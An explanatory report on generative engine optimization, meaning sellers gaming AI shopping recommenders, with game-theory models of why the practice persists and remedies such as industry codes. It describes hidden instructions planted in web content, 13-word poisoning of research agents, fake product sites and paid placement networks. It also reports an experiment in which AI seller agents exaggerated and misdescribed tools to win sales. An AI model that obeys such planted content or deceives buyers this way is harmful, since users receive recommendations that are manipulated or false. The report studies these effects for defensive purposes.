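# Incentive design to stop businesses competing by gaming AI recommenders

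## How AI assistants choose products and how sellers influence them

An AI recommender is an AI assistant, search engine or shopping agent that reads many sources and then suggests a product to a user or buys it for them. Examples include ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews that Google puts above its ordinary search results. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 measurement that roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations were requests for product and service recommendations.

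Sellers try to get their products into AI assistants' answers through generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing or placing content so that AI recommenders mention or cite it more often. Some GEO is honest, but some is gaming, meaning effort that raises a seller's chance of being recommended without improving its product. When all the sellers in a market game recommendations, most of the gain disappears and the recommendations can get worse. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do worse when all defect than when none does.

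### From a question to a named product

The software first turns one question into several searches, a step called query fan-out. In its guide for website owners, Google gives the example of a user with a weedy lawn, for whom the model may search separately for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention.

The system then retrieves web pages that match those searches. For shopping questions, it also uses structured data such as prices and product descriptions. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, merchants and third-party providers supply this data, and shops on Shopify send it automatically. Users see little of what the search returns. When Uberti-Bona Marin's team queried ChatGPT through its API, the interface for software developers, the search returned about 37 pages per question on average and the answer cited about three.

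The software then combines the retrieved text, the listings and the user's question into one prompt, the text that a language model reads before it writes.

The model weighs this material alongside what it learned in training. OpenAI says the products ChatGPT shows depend partly on responses it generates before considering any search results. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) audited three engines and found that brands in the most popular fifth got 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions and citations as the average brand in their sector. In the same audit, at least one retrieved source named the brand in 95.5% of GPT's brand mentions, 97.3% of Perplexity's and 60.9% of Gemini's. The high figures could mean that the retrieved pages determine which brands get mentioned, or that famous brands appear in almost any set of pages, so they don't show how much training matters.

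Last, the model writes an answer that names a few products and often picks a favourite. Uberti-Bona Marin's team put 117 real shopping questions to the consumer versions of these systems, three times each. Where ChatGPT recommended products, it stated a first-person preference in 79% of answers, against 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. On average, two ChatGPT answers to the same question shared only 18% of the products they named between them, though this figure is somewhat low because the count treated variant names as different products. A seller can therefore improve its odds of being named, but it can't secure a fixed place in these answers as it might hope to hold the top spot in search results.

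### Which inputs a seller can reach

| What the recommender reads | Who writes it |
|---|---|
| Product pages, product feeds, prices, company blogs | The seller |
| News-style articles, press releases, forum posts, reviews, "best of" lists on other sites | Other people, whom the seller can pay |
| The user's question and saved preferences, the ranking system, the model's training, the assistant's safety rules | The user or the AI company |

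Sellers can have some influence even over the bottom row. *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (Phan Nay, 2026) describes companies that hide instructions in web content so that an assistant will remember them as a trusted source. No seller can edit a trained model, but text it publishes today may end up in the next model's training data.

The mix of sources behind an AI answer depends on what the user asks. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) sorted these sources into brand-owned sites, independent media and community platforms. When users were still weighing their options, independent media supplied 59% to 86% of citations. When they were ready to buy, brand-owned sites, which sellers control, supplied 52% to 68%. Reviews may not offset sellers' influence, because ChatGPT's review summaries draw on public websites, and OpenAI states that it does not verify the reviews or ratings.

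### What sellers do now

The most visible tactic is for a company to publish a ranked list on its own blog with its own product on top. In June 2026 The Atlantic's *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized* reported at least 60 such lists from Shopify, which sells software for online shops. Figma, a design platform, had published at least six, and the project-management company ClickUp nearly 300. When the magazine's reporter asked ChatGPT for the best way to set up an online storefront, the chatbot put Shopify first and cited Shopify's own rankings.

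This tactic may be becoming less effective. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* reported a 30% drop in one month in how often AI models cited self-serving lists, based on over two million citations, though Seer is a marketing agency with services to sell. In November 2026, Google told chief marketing officers to stop publishing "Top 10" lists, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example*.

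Other sellers plant mentions of their products where real customers talk. Koebler (2026) reported on June 3, in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, that the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, were banning new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Companies selling them had flooded the forum with posts meant for chatbots to pick up.

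Very little text may be enough to get a product into an AI-written report. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested AI systems that run many searches and write up a report. They altered search results inside a simulation, so nothing false reached the live web. When the search returned a page to which they had added as few as 13 words of promotion, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the planted product. Running many searches gives less protection than one would expect, because the searches keep returning the same few pages. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison set. The full test covered only open research systems, since outsiders can't intercept the searches of OpenAI's or Google's products, so the rates may differ for those products.

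Reddit removes much of this material, but sellers keep posting it. TNW's *Reddit fights AI marketing ‘slop’ with its own AI* quotes an agency head who had got client posts into ChatGPT within a day, though Reddit later took some of them down. The sources ChatGPT cites also change. In August 2026, Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* reported a sudden fall in Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations.

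Few firms do all this themselves, and an industry now does it for them. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* names RedRover, which advertises brand placements on Reddit to change AI answers. Some vendors pay publishers to add a client's name to an existing article, then charge the client; Search Engine Land gives an example priced at $250. Others mostly measure and advise. Evertune, which analyses what chatbots write about brands, has more than 200 clients, according to The Star's *Chatbots are the new influencers brands must woo*, a New York Times story from early 2026.

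*GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed view of such a vendor. The researchers bought two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO vendor and followed the accounts that published them. This led them to 1,985 accounts on three content platforms, with 466,357 apparent paid placements, almost all for ordinary goods such as cosmetics and health products. Except for the two articles they had bought, the researchers inferred which placements were paid, and a human annotator agreed with 89% of their labels. On Bilibili, one of the three platforms, the median account had nine followers, which suggests that almost the only readers were machines.

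They then asked nine assistants the kind of questions from buyers that the articles were written to answer. Between 4.5% and 20% of the pages the assistants cited came from the network, depending on how strictly one attributes pages to it. Across eight of the assistants, answers named the network's clients 52% of the time, compared with 68% for the leading brand in each category.

That is a high rate for little-known brands, but it doesn't show what the clients gained by paying. Some clients had genuine press coverage, and those that published more were named no more often. Whether a client appeared depended mainly on the product category. A client appeared in at least 79% of answers in five categories, including home storage devices, but in at most 17% in four others, including cat food.

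Invented products give clearer evidence of seller influence, because an assistant has no other reason to name them. In March 2026 China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best of its kind within days. That July the marketer Deana Burke bought a web domain for $11.25 and put up a three-page site for a nonexistent deodorant. She added one blog post but no fake reviews, according to it-daily's *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf*. Three weeks later ChatGPT and other models were recommending the deodorant, in some cases ahead of brands in clinical trials, according to MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026).

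### Where honest GEO ends

Athenahealth, which sells software to medical practices, found in late 2024 that chatbots didn't know some of its products and relied on web pages that nobody had updated in years. It cleaned up its old content and published 250,000 words of new material over six months. The Star also reports that carmakers have put their entire owner's manuals online. Neither step makes the product better, so a strict definition of gaming would include both. But accurate detail helps a recommender match products to buyers, even when the match goes against the seller. A manual that gives a towing limit will lose the carmaker the customer with a heavy trailer, whereas Shopify's lists never send anyone to a rival.

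Google's spam policies cover techniques meant to deceive users or manipulate its systems. On May 15, 2026, Google clarified that these include attempts to manipulate generative AI responses, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). The policies forbid paid links that pass ranking credit and pages mass-produced mainly to influence rankings.

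Disputes arise, though, because it is hard for outsiders to judge a company's purpose in publishing content. Athenahealth's marketing chief said its 250,000 words were a way of "educating" chatbots. A luxury fashion brand went from five pieces of content a month to around 100 on the same theory, that detail helps with chatbots. Google, however, tells site owners they don't need to write in any special way for AI. Figma's spokesperson told The Atlantic that its lists help people understand what the product does and how it compares with others.

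Figma has a point about human readers, who will discount a ranking they find on its own site and so won't be fooled. The same page becomes gaming when a recommender gives it as much weight as an independent review, which the magazine reported chatbots tend to do.

### What changes from ordinary search

Sellers gamed search engines for decades before chatbots arrived. Google argues that the old defences still apply, because its AI features choose pages using its core ranking systems and rely on its existing spam filters. It also says that seeking "inauthentic mentions" is less useful than it might seem. The Chinese network lends this some support, since it showed no link between volume and naming. But two features of AI answers have no real counterpart in a page of links.

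Search engine users get a list of sites, can see who runs each one, and can open several. An AI recommender compares the options for the user and gives one answer, so a seller only needs to be mentioned in that answer and no longer has to win a click or persuade a sceptical reader.

The other change is that a language model reads rival pages together in its prompt, so a claim in one source can affect how it interprets the rest. In a list of search results, one page can push another down but can't alter how that page reads. One client of the network that Tang and colleagues studied, a bicycle brand, had paid for articles that ranked the makers as "one king and four queens", with itself as king. Baidu's assistant repeated that hierarchy in two of three runs, ranking the rivals as well as the client. In September 2026, most of its placements became articles that called rankings or AI answers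 misleading and then offered the brand's "real" standing. Such articles can affect how a model treats competing evidence in the same prompt, and hidden instructions are the extreme form of this tactic.

### Signals, cheap talk and a test for remedies

A signal is anything the recommender can use as evidence of quality. Travellers may treat a queue outside a restaurant as a signal, and AI recommenders can use ratings, badges, payment records and guarantees. Some signals are cheap talk, meaning claims that are as easy to make when false as when true. A bad café can paint "World's best coffee" on its window just as a good one can, and Burke's deodorant site consisted entirely of such claims.

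A rule is incentive-compatible if it makes honest behaviour each participant's best choice. For example, when parents have one child cut a cake and let the other pick the first piece, the cutter does best by cutting evenly.

Every remedy for gaming should be judged on whether it makes gaming cost more than it earns and whether the AI can check the signal without relying on text the seller controls. Burke spent $11.25 and about an hour on her website, so a rule that multiplied her costs by ten would still leave a real seller in profit after a few dozen sales. Even a quality badge from a scrupulous testing body fails the second test if the recommender sees only the badge's name on the seller's own page, where anyone could have typed it. The badge becomes useful evidence once the recommender can look it up in the testing body's records.

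## Why sellers keep gaming even when it stops paying

A seller deciding whether to stop gaming must choose between gaming alongside its rivals and being the only one that doesn't, because it can't return to the market as it was before anyone gamed. Two simple models from game theory show how this choice can keep a whole industry spending on GEO after the gains have gone.

### Two sellers and one choice

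Suppose two firms make equally good running shoes and together earn $100,000 a year from AI recommendations. If neither games, they split the money evenly. Gaming costs a firm $25,000 a year, and a firm that games alone takes 90% of the recommendations. If both game, their efforts cancel out, so they still split the money evenly but each pays the $25,000. The table gives one firm's profit in each case, and the other firm faces the same figures.

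| | Rival stays honest | Rival games |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm stays honest** | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| **Firm games** | $65,000 | $25,000 |

Gaming leaves the firm $15,000 better off whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both game and each earns $25,000, half of what it would have earned if neither had. This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm chooses once and can't respond to the other's choice. Firms that compete year after year may game less.

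A manager looking back over the year would be right to conclude that gaming hadn't paid, but stopping would still cut the firm's profit from $25,000 to $10,000.

The dilemma depends on how much gaming costs and how many recommendations it shifts. Here gaming costs $25,000 and shifts 40% of the recommendations, a share worth $40,000. If the cost rose above $40,000, or if gaming shifted fewer than 25% of the recommendations, neither firm would do it.

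### Five sellers and an open budget

Real firms also choose how much to spend. Economists model this as a contest in which each seller's share of a prize V equals its share of total spending. A seller that spends x when total spending is X earns Vx/X − x. One more dollar raises its winnings by V(X − x)/X², so it keeps spending until that gain falls to one dollar. When n equal sellers do this, each spends (n − 1)V/n².

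With five sellers and a prize of $100,000, each spends $16,000 to win a fifth of the prize, or $20,000. Each would get the same share if nobody spent anything. But no seller can do better by acting alone. If one halved its budget, its share would drop to 11% and its profit would fall from $4,000 to about $3,100. If it doubled its budget, its share would rise to a third, but its profit would fall to about $1,300.

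Together the five sellers spend $80,000 on gaming to compete for the $100,000 prize. Two sellers would spend half the prize's value and ten would spend 90% of it, so as more sellers join, each spends less but the total gets closer to the full value of the prize.

Agreements to limit spending are fragile in this model. If the five sellers agreed to spend only $1,000 each, each would keep $19,000. But a seller that broke the agreement and spent $16,000 would take 80% of the prize and keep $64,000.

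The model assumes a prize of fixed size, which is a reasonable first guess for AI answers, since an answer names only a few products. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in a model of AI search in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*. In their model, publishers compete for a fixed total of exposure, so their combined payoff is that total minus what they lose by changing their content from what they would otherwise have written.

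Dekel's team also proved that spending may never settle down. When the system gives all the exposure to the page that best fits its answer, in some cases a publisher can always gain by rewriting, because a slightly better fit wins everything, much as a slightly higher bid wins an auction.

### What happened when rivals joined in

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) reports an early test on two commercial products, Bing and Perplexity. The researchers filled their own website with pages for invented products, hid instructions to the AI in some of them, and had Bing and Perplexity search the site and recommend something. With four competing listings, a seller with an honest page would always have gained by adding hidden instructions, however many competitors had already done so. Yet as the attacks spread, all the listings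 got fewer recommendations than when nobody attacked.

Claude 3 Opus, the model that Perplexity ran in this test, often refused to recommend anything when its input contained several attacks. Sellers in the contest model compete for a fixed sum, but in this test their attacks reduced it.

This experiment is now dated, since the models are from 2024 and Microsoft was already adding protections when the researchers published. They also steered the search to their own site, so the pages didn't compete with the rest of the web. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of GEO research, accepts that the attacks interfere with one another but notes that the experiments don't show how the open web would settle.

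Honest rewriting shows a milder version of the same pattern. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested nine ways of improving a page for AI readers, such as polishing its prose or adding a summary at the top. Only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area gave a significant gain. The best method moved a retail product about a third of a place up the list when one seller used it, and the average gain shrank towards zero as adoption spread to all ten sellers. Some of that shrinkage is arithmetic, because one product can only move up a list if another moves down.

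Sellers may also keep going because results vary between products. In the same data, 26% of the retail products rose with the best method, 13% fell and the rest did not move. A seller that pays for a rewrite and then rises can easily credit the rewrite, and one that falls may decide it needs a better one. Puerto's team used small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and none of the methods worked on the Claude model.

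*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, June 2026) tested something closer to ordinary marketing. Chu and Hou showed three models (GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) ten skincare products with the same price, rating and ingredients. One was a well-known brand such as CeraVe, and the other nine were invented. They then added a fabricated claim of clinical backing to the descriptions of some invented brands and kept the known brand's description neutral. The competition experiment produced 4,745 valid trials in two formats, and the shares below come from the format that asked for a single recommendation.

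| Rivals that game | Known brand's share | Share of each gaming rival | All nine rivals together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 0% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% | 24.6% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% | 6.2% |

When only one rival gamed the models, it took four-fifths of the recommendations. When all nine rivals made the same kind of claim, the claim no longer distinguished their products, and the models went back to recommending the familiar brand. Rivals that stayed honest while others gamed received no recommendations in any of 1,414 trials.

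In separate two-product comparisons, Chu and Hou found that an invented brand beat the known brand 73% of the time when it made the claim and about 4% of the time when it didn't. To win as often through real improvements, the brand would have needed a rating 0.17 stars higher, a 15% price cut or nearly twice as many reviews. Writing the claim costs nothing, which makes it cheap talk.

The 0.17 figure is rough, though, because Chu and Hou measured the effects of the claim and of better ratings in separate experiments and then matched them up. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) tests a marketing sentence against price in a single choice, by raising the product's price until the sentence wins only half the time. Six kinds of sentence each won at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but their value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. Sentences with win rates near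 100%, like the clinical claim's 99% on Gemini, can therefore differ greatly in value. Most of the models the paper tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

### Whether it is a true dilemma

Universal gaming left the unknown brands in Chu and Hou's experiment slightly better off. The models never recommended these brands when nobody gamed, so they had nothing to lose, and each got 0.7% of the recommendations when everybody did. Chu and Hou describe their result as a prisoner's dilemma, but that would require universal gaming to leave every player worse off.

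Chu and Hou measure the payoff from gaming as a seller's chance of being recommended minus that of a rival that stays honest in the same market. The payoff falls from +0.802 when one seller games to +0.007 when all nine do. The advantage nearly disappears as others copy it, but this measure doesn't compare the outcome with a market in which nobody games.

So if every brand games the recommender, the unknown brands can be worse off only because of what they spend on gaming. Suppose again that the recommendations are worth $100,000. Gaming then brings in $80,200 for a lone rival, $15,000 each for three, $4,100 each for six and about $700 each for nine. If gaming costs $10,000, rivals will stop joining somewhere between the third and the sixth. If it costs $11.25, the price of the fake deodorant's web domain, all nine will join and come out slightly ahead. A brand loses money only if it commits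 before it knows how many others will, for instance by signing a year's contract with a GEO agency.

The known brand gains most when gaming is widespread. It lost 80% of the recommendations when one rival gamed, but only 6% when nine did, without spending anything on defence. Once one small competitor has started gaming, the market leader is better off if the other eight follow.

The dilemma applies to sellers that already have recommendations to lose, such as the two shoe firms and those behind the four listings on Bing and Perplexity. Newcomers seem to need to game the recommender to get recommended at all, so they have little reason to want everyone to stop.

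All of this depends on the models recommending familiar brands, which they may not do when a search step chooses the products they see. Chu and Hou ran a small check in which software first picked five of the ten products by how closely their text matched the question. When nobody gamed, the known brand was never among the five, so the models never recommended it. When the software passed all ten to the models, they recommended the known brand every time, as before.

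### What newer models change

Sellers would have less reason to game AI recommenders if newer models ignored gaming. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. In November, the researchers invented 80 brands and published six pages for each, all describing the same product at almost the same price. One page had the original text, and the other five had rewrites, each made with a different GEO method. They gave the six links to ChatGPT with GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 Thinking and Grok, and asked each assistant for a ranking.

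One method, CORE, came first for 76% of the brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, and the next best version trailed by at least 56 percentage points. Chance would give each version about 17%. CORE repeatedly revises the text based on how AI models rank it. Kong's team had also fed it some of ChatGPT's rankings, which may inflate the ChatGPT figure, but they didn't use Gemini or Grok in that final tuning.

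Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, ranked the original first more often than any other version and ranked CORE's version last on average, though it read the same texts directly rather than visiting the pages. Resistance to gaming therefore seems to vary between developers more than it improves with time, and a seller can't know which assistant its next customer will use.

Fact-checking wouldn't have stopped the winning method, CORE. Kong's team used software to flag any number in a rewritten description that the product's specifications didn't support. It flagged all 80 descriptions from a method that adds statistics, but only 6 of the 320 from the other four methods, including CORE. The winning text mostly avoided unsupported numbers and still beat an honest description of an identical product.

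GEO methods also improve, which restarts the competition whenever it seems to be over. In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read rivals' pages and choose tactics in response. They measured how much of an AI answer drew on a given page when the AI had five pages to use. An untouched page supplied about 20%, one with added statistics 23%, and one rewritten by the best earlier method 28%. The new method reached nearly 33%. Its advantage shrank as rivals optimized too, though more slowly than the other methods' advantages did.

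Those figures come from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that was already a year old. They suggest why budgets don't settle at the level the contest model predicts. Each new method gives its first users a head start like the one the lone skincare rival had, and the others then have to pay to catch up.

Kong's team always tested with five of six pages rewritten, so their results can't show how the gain changes as rivals join in. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* recommends testing with none, a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the pages optimized, because one seller's gain is a poor guide to what happens once everyone copies it. The evidence shows that sellers are still tempted to game the assistants of late 2026, but how fast the reward fades is less certain.

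### Why the harm falls on buyers

The payoff table for the shoe firms has no entry for the buyer, and none was needed because the shoes were equally good. The skincare products were identical too. Buyers suffer when products differ and gaming hides the difference.

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which tools differed widely in quality. They used twenty real data-gathering tools from Apify, an online software store, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram. They ran every tool on 360 questions per platform, such as a given product's bestseller rank, to establish which questions each tool could answer. The best Amazon tool could answer 92% of the questions, and four of the ten could answer none.

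They then had AI agents act as sellers and buyers. Each tool had a seller agent that saw a real sample of the tool's output, every rival's description, and how often buyers had picked each tool in the last round. Its instructions gave it one aim, to be selected more often, and did not mention honesty or exaggeration. Over nineteen rounds, it could rewrite the tool's description, using up to 300 characters. Buyer agents saw only the descriptions and chose one tool per question.

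The sellers ran on five models in turn, and with all five, their tool descriptions came to promise more data, including data the tools mostly failed to return. The amount of exaggeration depended on the model. With Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it stayed mild and buyers kept finding tools that worked. Buyers' success rate never ended more than seven points below where it started.

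Under Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied the wording of the most popular tools until the descriptions looked alike, and buyers chose the first tool listed for 61% to 79% of their questions. The list order was random, so these choices were effectively random. Buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

One Amazon tool was a database of sellers' contact details that could not answer any of the 360 questions. Buyers never chose it while its description was accurate. From the fourth round, its agent described it as a product-data tool, and buyers chose it as many as 53 times a round. The agent twice went back to an accurate description, and each time sales stopped until it copied its competitors again.

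Sellers as a group lost no sales in this collapse. Buyers made 360 purchases in every round whether or not the tools worked, so exaggeration only moved sales from good tools to bad ones. The best Amazon tool's share fell from 63% to 11%, while the four useless tools went from no sales to hundreds. In a real store, buyers would have paid for answers they never received.

The buyers couldn't punish sellers either. Each purchase was a new session with no memory of earlier failures, and the researchers withheld vendor names and sales figures so that only the wording could matter. A store with ratings or repeat customers would probably do better than this one. But it would also give sellers more signals to game, and an assistant that handles each request separately is more like these buyers than like a shopper who remembers being cheated.

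The seller software's restraint protected buyers under the other four models, even though the market still rewarded exaggeration. Restraint was also easy to add. When the researchers appended one sentence asking the Gemini sellers to describe only what their tool returned, buyers succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 41% at the same stage without it. But the vendor writes those instructions, and the vendor of a useless tool gains by leaving that sentence out.

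All ten sellers in each test market ran on the same model, whereas sellers in a real store would use a mix of models. Nobody knows whether a few heavy exaggerators in a mixed market would lead the restrained sellers to exaggerate too, or just take their sales.

### When gaming can help buyers

Gaming doesn't always make a market less informative. In *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, Dellarocas (2006) showed that firms' anonymous praise of their own products can help readers if better firms post more of it.

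Suppose two restaurants deserve ratings of 4.2 and 3.8. If the better one inflates its rating by 0.6 and the weaker one by 0.2, readers see 4.8 and 4.0. The gap has doubled, so it is easier to see among noisy reviews. Even an AI recommender that took every rating at face value would rank the two correctly, though it would overrate both. If the weaker restaurant inflates by 0.6 and the better one by only 0.2, both show 4.4 and the ratings no longer show which is better.

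Dellarocas also found that the helpful case requires an extra fake post to be worth more, after costs, to a better firm than to a worse one. This is plausible for restaurants, because a new diner at a good one may come back for years, while a diner at a bad one pays for only one meal. The good restaurant can therefore afford to spend more on attracting new diners.

He still found that, where honest opinions are precise enough, every type of firm and society as a whole would be better off if manipulation were impossible. Firms keep manipulating because readers expect inflated scores and discount them all, so an honest firm looks worse than it is. He called this a "rat race", and it is the same problem the shoe firms had. His finding may apply more strongly to an AI recommender that can read thousands of honest reviews, because any help manipulation might give would matter less.

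For AI recommenders, the helpful case needs buyers who can leave and some penalty for false claims. A software subscription comes close, because a customer will cancel if the product doesn't work, and the seller will have spent money to win only one month's fee. The restrained markets in the Toolflation experiment also came close. Sellers there mostly added real features of their tools to the descriptions, useless tools won almost no sales, and in 11 of the 16 markets buyers were more successful than with the original descriptions.

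Where false claims carry no penalty, sellers with no sales have more to gain from them than the market leader does. The best Amazon tool already had 63% of the sales and could gain little by boasting. The contact database and the fake deodorant that ChatGPT recommended had no sales, so they could only gain.

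## The case for restraint by agreement or by law

Companies that sell the same kind of product usually compete for years. A shoe firm that gains $15,000 by gaming this year will face the same rival next year, and if it expects the rival to retaliate, it may prefer to stay honest. Sellers could therefore refrain from gaming without any change to the AI recommender. Where the fear of retaliation is too weak, law can add a penalty that doesn't depend on what rivals notice.

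### How retaliation can keep two sellers honest

Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, calculated how strong that fear has to be. In the model, two sellers of identical products decide in each round, which could be a month or a year, whether to game the recommender. The whole market is worth 1 per round.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
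|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a seller's gaming works in a given round | 0.9, 0.56 or 0.3 |
| c | Cost of gaming per round, as a share of the market's value | 0.05 |
| β | Share of the market's value that survives when both sellers' gaming works and the answers get worse | 0.4 |
| δ | Value today of a dollar of profit in the next round (the discount factor) | 0.6 |

A seller that games alone wins the whole market with probability p and otherwise gets half. If both game, each can expect half the market, minus half of the damage that follows when both succeed, which happens with probability p². The payoffs for one round are therefore:

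| | Rival stays honest | Rival games |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller stays honest** | R = 1/2 | S = (1 − p)/2 |
| **Seller games** | T = 1/2 + p/2 − c | Q = 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c |

Now suppose both sellers cooperate until someone defects: each stays honest as long as the other does, and after the first breach both game in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy "grim trigger". A seller that always stays honest earns R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A seller that breaks the truce earns T once and Q ever after, for a total of T + δQ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well when

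δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − Q) = (p − 2c)/(p − βp² + p²).

T − R is the extra profit a seller makes by gaming first, and T − Q is how far its profit then falls once the others game too. The larger T − R is relative to T − Q, the more a seller must care about the future to hold back. A higher cost c always lowers this threshold, and so does heavier market damage.

### A better filter can break the truce

The effect of the success rate p is less obvious. Here are the results for three success rates.

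| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.56 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit in the round when a seller games alone (T) | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Profit per round once both game (Q) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Total from breaking the truce | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.23 |
| Total from staying honest | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Lowest δ at which honesty holds | 0.577 | 0.615 | 0.565 |

When gaming succeeds 90% of the time, sellers with a δ of 0.6 refrain from it because retaliation would ruin the market for both of them. If the platform improves its filters and the success rate falls to 56%, a seller gains less by gaming first, but retaliation does much less harm, so gaming becomes the better choice. Sellers refrain again only when the success rate drops below about 38%. In this example, gaming is the better choice only at success rates between about 38% and 73%.

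The margin is thin (1.26 against 1.25), so the example shows only that a better filter can backfire, and the effect may be small. The backfire also depends on permanent retaliation. If the rival retaliates for one round and then forgives, Hu's condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 2c/p, and a lower success rate always makes restraint easier. But one round of retaliation is a weaker threat. The threshold for δ is 0.89 at p = 0.9 and 0.82 at p = 0.56, so sellers with a δ of 0.6 would game in both cases.

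The threshold also depends on whether sellers pay for gaming in every round, as with a monthly GEO agency contract, or mostly once, as with a fake product site. If the seller pays c only the first time, the threshold at p = 0.9 rises from 0.58 to 0.62, and the truce fails there as well.

### The futile defence region

Hu then lets sellers choose how aggressively to game, with the platform's defences capping their success rate. In the example, a seller that breaks the truce profits most at a success rate of about 0.556. Lowering the cap from 0.9 to 0.6 does not reduce that profit, because the seller can still choose 0.556. Hu calls this range of ineffective caps the "futile defence region". The cap has to fall below 0.556 to reduce the seller's profit, and below 0.38 to restore restraint.

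Hu's calculation assumes that both sellers use the same success rate from then on, so the seller that attacks first also decides how strongly its rival retaliates. A rival would more likely retaliate with the strongest method it has. In that case, the original fear of a ruinous fight keeps both sellers honest when the maximum success rate is 0.9, and a cap of 0.6 is worse than futile because it removes that fear.

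Cheap methods are a bigger problem for platforms. If the cost of gaming falls along with its success rate, weak gaming can be profitable however low the platform caps that rate. With the same δ and β, gaming that works one time in ten and costs 1% of the market's value is still worth the retaliation. Planting the 13 words that got products into AI-written reports costs far less than that in most markets. Hu therefore recommends combining filters with measures that raise the cost of gaming, including legal penalties, and with reputation systems that make sellers value future rounds more.

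### Why real markets are harder

The model has only two sellers. With more sellers, one that games alone still takes the whole market, but it loses only its own small share when the others retaliate. At p = 0.9, with the other figures unchanged, the threshold for δ rises from 0.58 with two sellers to 0.74 with three, 0.85 with five and 0.91 with ten. These figures correct an error in Hu's formula for many sellers, which credits every seller that games with a lone winner's whole prize. They keep Hu's assumption that the market is damaged only if every seller's gaming succeeds. If two successes were enough, the threshold for five sellers would still be about 0.80.

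Hu finds that restraint gets easier when many sellers are already gaming, because each one gains less by joining in. But that can't protect a truce that everyone still keeps, since the first seller to break it would be the only one gaming.

The model also assumes that each seller sees what the other did at the end of every round. Hu calls this the best case for cooperation, because real sellers see only rankings, citations and traffic. These can change even when no seller does anything. In *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded 30 questions and put both versions to seven OpenAI and Gemini models. For the Gemini models, every rewording changed which websites the answer cited. So a shoe firm that disappears from an answer can't tell whether its rival cheated or a customer phrased the question differently.

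Under grim trigger, a single false alarm of this kind leads sellers to game the recommender permanently. In the example with p = 0.9, a 4% chance of a false alarm per round is enough to make gaming the better choice, because the truce will probably collapse anyway and a seller may as well take the one-time gain first.

Short-lived firms have even less reason to hold back. A shop with a 50% chance of closing before the next round can't value future profits at more than 50 cents on the dollar, which is below the threshold in all three columns of the table above. Newcomers also have no market share to lose. One throwaway brand can end a truce among ten established ones. Hu shows that when sellers differ, the truce depends on whichever one has the most to gain from breaking it, whether because gaming costs it less, it succeeds more often or it cares less about the future.

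In the model, restraint is more likely among a few durable brands that watch each other closely. It depends on how much each firm values the next round, and a round lasts only as long as rivals take to notice a breach and respond. A company that discounts profits by 10% a year has a δ of about 0.99 if its rivals respond within a month, well above even the threshold for ten sellers. So two or three big shoe brands could plausibly hold back for years, provided they can tell when one of them has cheated.

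### Industry codes and who would monitor them

A written code could help with that, because it settles in advance what counts as cheating. China moved first. After the consumer-rights broadcast of March 2026, regulators and experts warned of "artificial intelligence data poisoning" (Cheng, 2026, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*). The China Advertising Association and platforms such as Xiaohongshu, a social network, started work on standards and enforcement (OECD, 2026, *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China*). By October the country had voluntary GEO standards covering visibility metrics, vendor contracts, pricing and manipulation. *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) recommended them as a model for Western marketers.

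Rules for vendors make sense because there are fewer vendors than sellers. If a vendor like the one behind the Chinese network of paid articles followed a code, many sellers would stop gaming AI recommenders at once. But if the code is voluntary, clients who want results can move to a vendor that hasn't signed it.
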